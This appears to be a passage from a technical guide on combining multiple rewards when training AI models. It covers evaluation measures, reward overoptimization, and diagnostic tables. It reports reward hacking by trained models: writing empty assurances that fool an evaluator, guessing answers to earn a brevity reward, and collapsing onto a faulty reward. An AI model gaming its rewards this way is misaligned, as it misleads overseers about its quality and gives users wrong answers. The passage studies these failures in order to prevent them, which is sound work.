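A's responses are both helpful and safe 80% of the time, compared with 60% for B. Only counting failures response by response shows this difference.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use a similar count for image generators, reporting the share of images that beat a baseline on every reward and the share that are worse on every reward. With their method, 48% of images improved on two rewards at once, but only 17% improved on all four.

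The scores should come from judges that played no part in training and are not too similar to the training reward. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator for 400 steps on one reward, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, and a second measure of the match between image and text rose by 6.2%, but scores from two models of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who checked only the second matching measure would have thought the training was a success.

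Held-out judges can also disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two judges from different model families. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended tasks, it is therefore safer to use several judges and have people check a sample.

The number of test prompts matters too. *What Broke & Why* mentions a test that ranked models differently after the author expanded it from 36 samples to 500. For a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 prompts and about 4 with 500. Detecting rare failures requires even larger samples, since a model with no failures in 300 responses could still have a failure rate of up to 1%.

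Results should also show how performance varies across kinds of prompt. If a model fails on 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 30% of medical ones, and medical prompts make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is only about 2%.

### Comparing sets of policies

Some methods produce a set of policies, each for a different trade-off. The most common measure of the whole set is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) between the set and a reference point.

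With a reference point of (−1, −1), policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) each cover a rectangle with an area of 11. The rectangles overlap in a square with an area of 1, so the set has a hypervolume of 21. A policy worth (4, 4) covers 25, of which the other two already cover 9, so adding it raises the hypervolume by 16, to 37.

The expected utility measure instead takes the average over possible users, each of whom picks their favourite policy from the set $S$:

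$$\text{EU}(S)=E_u\Big[\max_{\pi\in S}u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)\Big].$$

Suppose every user's utility $u$ is a weighted sum, and the weight on the first objective is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The set with two policies has an expected utility of 7.5. Adding (4, 4) leaves it at 7.5 because none of these users would choose the new policy. If every user's utility were instead the lower of the two values, adding (4, 4) would raise the expected utility from 0 to 4.

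Hypervolume therefore rises by 76% for a policy that is useless to the first group of users and the best available for the second. A developer has to decide what the users' utility might look like before choosing a measure. Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume isn't applicable when the utility is known to be linear, and generally recommend utility-based measures.

A distant reference point can make the increase in hypervolume from an added policy almost unnoticeable, as in the Deep Sea Treasure results. With the reference point at (−100, −100), adding a policy at (4, 4) raises the hypervolume only from 12,000 to 12,016.

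Expected utility depends on the assumed distribution of users. Adding a policy worth (6, 6) to the original pair raises expected utility from 7.5 to 7.6 when all weights are equally likely, but from 5.5 to 6 when every user's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximum utility loss avoids this assumption by measuring the most that any user could lose by choosing from this set instead of the best possible set. Without (6, 6), the maximum loss is 1, for a user who weights both rewards equally.

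None of these measures shows whether a model that takes weights as an input actually follows them. Jiang and colleagues add two measures that help test this. The first is the proportion of the model's results that none of its other results dominates. The second, an ordering score, measures how consistently the results follow the stated weights. In their tests, a version with a graph neural network reached a much higher hypervolume on large problems, but each objective followed its weight somewhat less closely.

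Hayes and colleagues also recommend testing every policy again before choosing one. The values from a learning algorithm are estimates, and picking the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose estimates are too high.

### When a reward stops tracking quality

Even if every reward rises, the model may be getting worse, because training can push a reward past the point where higher scores mean better quality. This is called overoptimization.

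*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimization for a single reward. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. As optimization continued, the scores that the large reward model gave the language models' responses first rose and then fell.

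Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model and its training data. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The researchers developed this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

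Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

### More judges of the same objective

Whether combining rewards reduces exploitation depends partly on whether they estimate the same objective. If they do, they form an ensemble, and averaging them removes only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces overoptimization when the reward models are right on average.

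Judges share many mistakes. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, five judges scored 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for only 10%. This was still 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single judges.

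If two judges both give a response 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with both judges overrating it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell these cases apart using only the judges' scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was right.

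Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1% limited the damage to a slight decline.

### Adding rewards for different objectives

Adding a reward for a different objective can create a new way to get a high total reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on mathematics problems with two rewards. One was 1 for a correct answer, the other was 1 for a response under 200 tokens, and each was 0 otherwise. All runs used the same starting model, data and amount of training. The table gives results on unseen problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

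| Training reward | Problems solved at least once in four tries | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward normalized, then added | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With every version of the weighted sum, the model stopped reasoning and just guessed the answer. The brevity reward measured length perfectly, so the model had no measurement error to exploit. Training favored the reward that was easiest to earn, which is not necessarily the least accurate one. The gate in the last row kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

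Li and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of GRPO always ends up with the easier behaviour if the rule treats the two rewards alike. Suppose one behaviour always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while another is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The unweighted sum favours the first behaviour, 1.10 to 1.01, despite its poor accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues saw the same kind of change within five training steps. The total of their three rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They tracked the share of responses that were wrong but short and well formatted, and these quickly became dominant. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two rewards raised final accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, still below the 55.9% measured before training.

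Some weighted sums avoid this failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, adding a brevity reward nearly halved the length of solutions with no significant loss of accuracy. The target length was 200 to 500 characters, so a bare guess would have been too short to qualify for the reward.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Equal weights improved all three and did almost as well as adjusted weights. However, the same reward model scored the outputs in both training and testing, so this result can't rule out overoptimization.

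### Bad weights or bad training

When a model ends up with the wrong behaviour, either the weights give that behaviour the highest score or training has failed to find a policy with a higher weighted score. Another experiment by Li and colleagues provides enough data to distinguish these explanations. They replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately faulty one that rewarded negative answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. At every weight they tried for this reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, a 1.7-billion-parameter model eventually gave almost nothing but negative answers.

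The collapsed models were correct about 2.5% of the time. A model trained on correctness alone was correct 31% of the time and gave negative answers 3.6% of the time. We can score both kinds of model with the same weighted sum.

| Weight on negative answers | Collapsed model | Model trained on correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

With a weight of 0.5, the collapsed model has the higher score, so the problem is the weights. With a weight of 0.1, it scores less than half as high as a policy the same network can represent, which points to a problem in training instead. The two models would tie at a weight of about 0.23. Li and colleagues attribute the failure at low weights to GRPO's normalization canceling the weight whenever no response in a group is correct.

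The training algorithm made a large difference in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. With the same three equally weighted rewards, final accuracy was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO. Li and colleagues got almost no benefit from normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does. Their 200-token limit may have made it harder for answers to be both brief and correct than the softer length reward that Yuan and colleagues used.

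### From symptom to remedy

The table lists common symptoms with a first test for each. The remedies are starting points, since one symptom can have several causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward saturates early | It is much easier to earn than the others | Plot each reward's mean and its spread within groups | Reduce its weight as it nears its maximum, or pay it only when the harder objective succeeds |
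| Behaviour ignores the weights | Normalization cancels them, or one objective is too easy | Run short trials with very different weights, and calculate the advantages for a few groups by hand | Change the normalization, or gate the easy reward |
| Small weight changes cause jumps | The best policies are at corners joined by a flat face | Compare weighted scores just before and after the jump, which should be nearly equal | Strengthen the KL penalty, mix the two policies, or use Chebyshev scalarization |
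| Averages look good while single responses are lopsided | High scores offset low ones | Count the responses that fail at least one objective | Multiply the scores, or use a gate |
| A reward falls although its weight is positive | It conflicts with another objective, or whitening has made its effective weight negative | Train on that reward alone, and calculate the effective weights | Raise its weight, set a minimum level, or correct the transformation |
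| Training scores rise while held-out scores fall | The model exploits errors in a reward, or an easy reward has taken over | Plot every reward separately, and read responses from before and after the fall | Return to an earlier saved version, then repair or gate the reward, or add prompts with known answers |

One reward can fall even when training is working as intended. With weights of 0.5 each, a move from (6, 6) to (10, 4) lowers the second reward but raises the weighted score from 6 to 7. If the developer finds this trade-off unacceptable, the weights or the rule for combining the rewards need to change. If the weighted score has fallen too, the problem is more likely to be in training.

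A developer can find out which reward is most open to shortcuts by training briefly on each one alone and measuring how far the model moves from its starting point. Li and colleagues trained for 300 steps on each reward and measured the movement as KL divergence per token. In their mathematics tests, the secondary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the correctness reward did. A large movement is a reason to read that model's responses before adding the reward to a sum, but a small one doesn't prove that the reward measures what people want.
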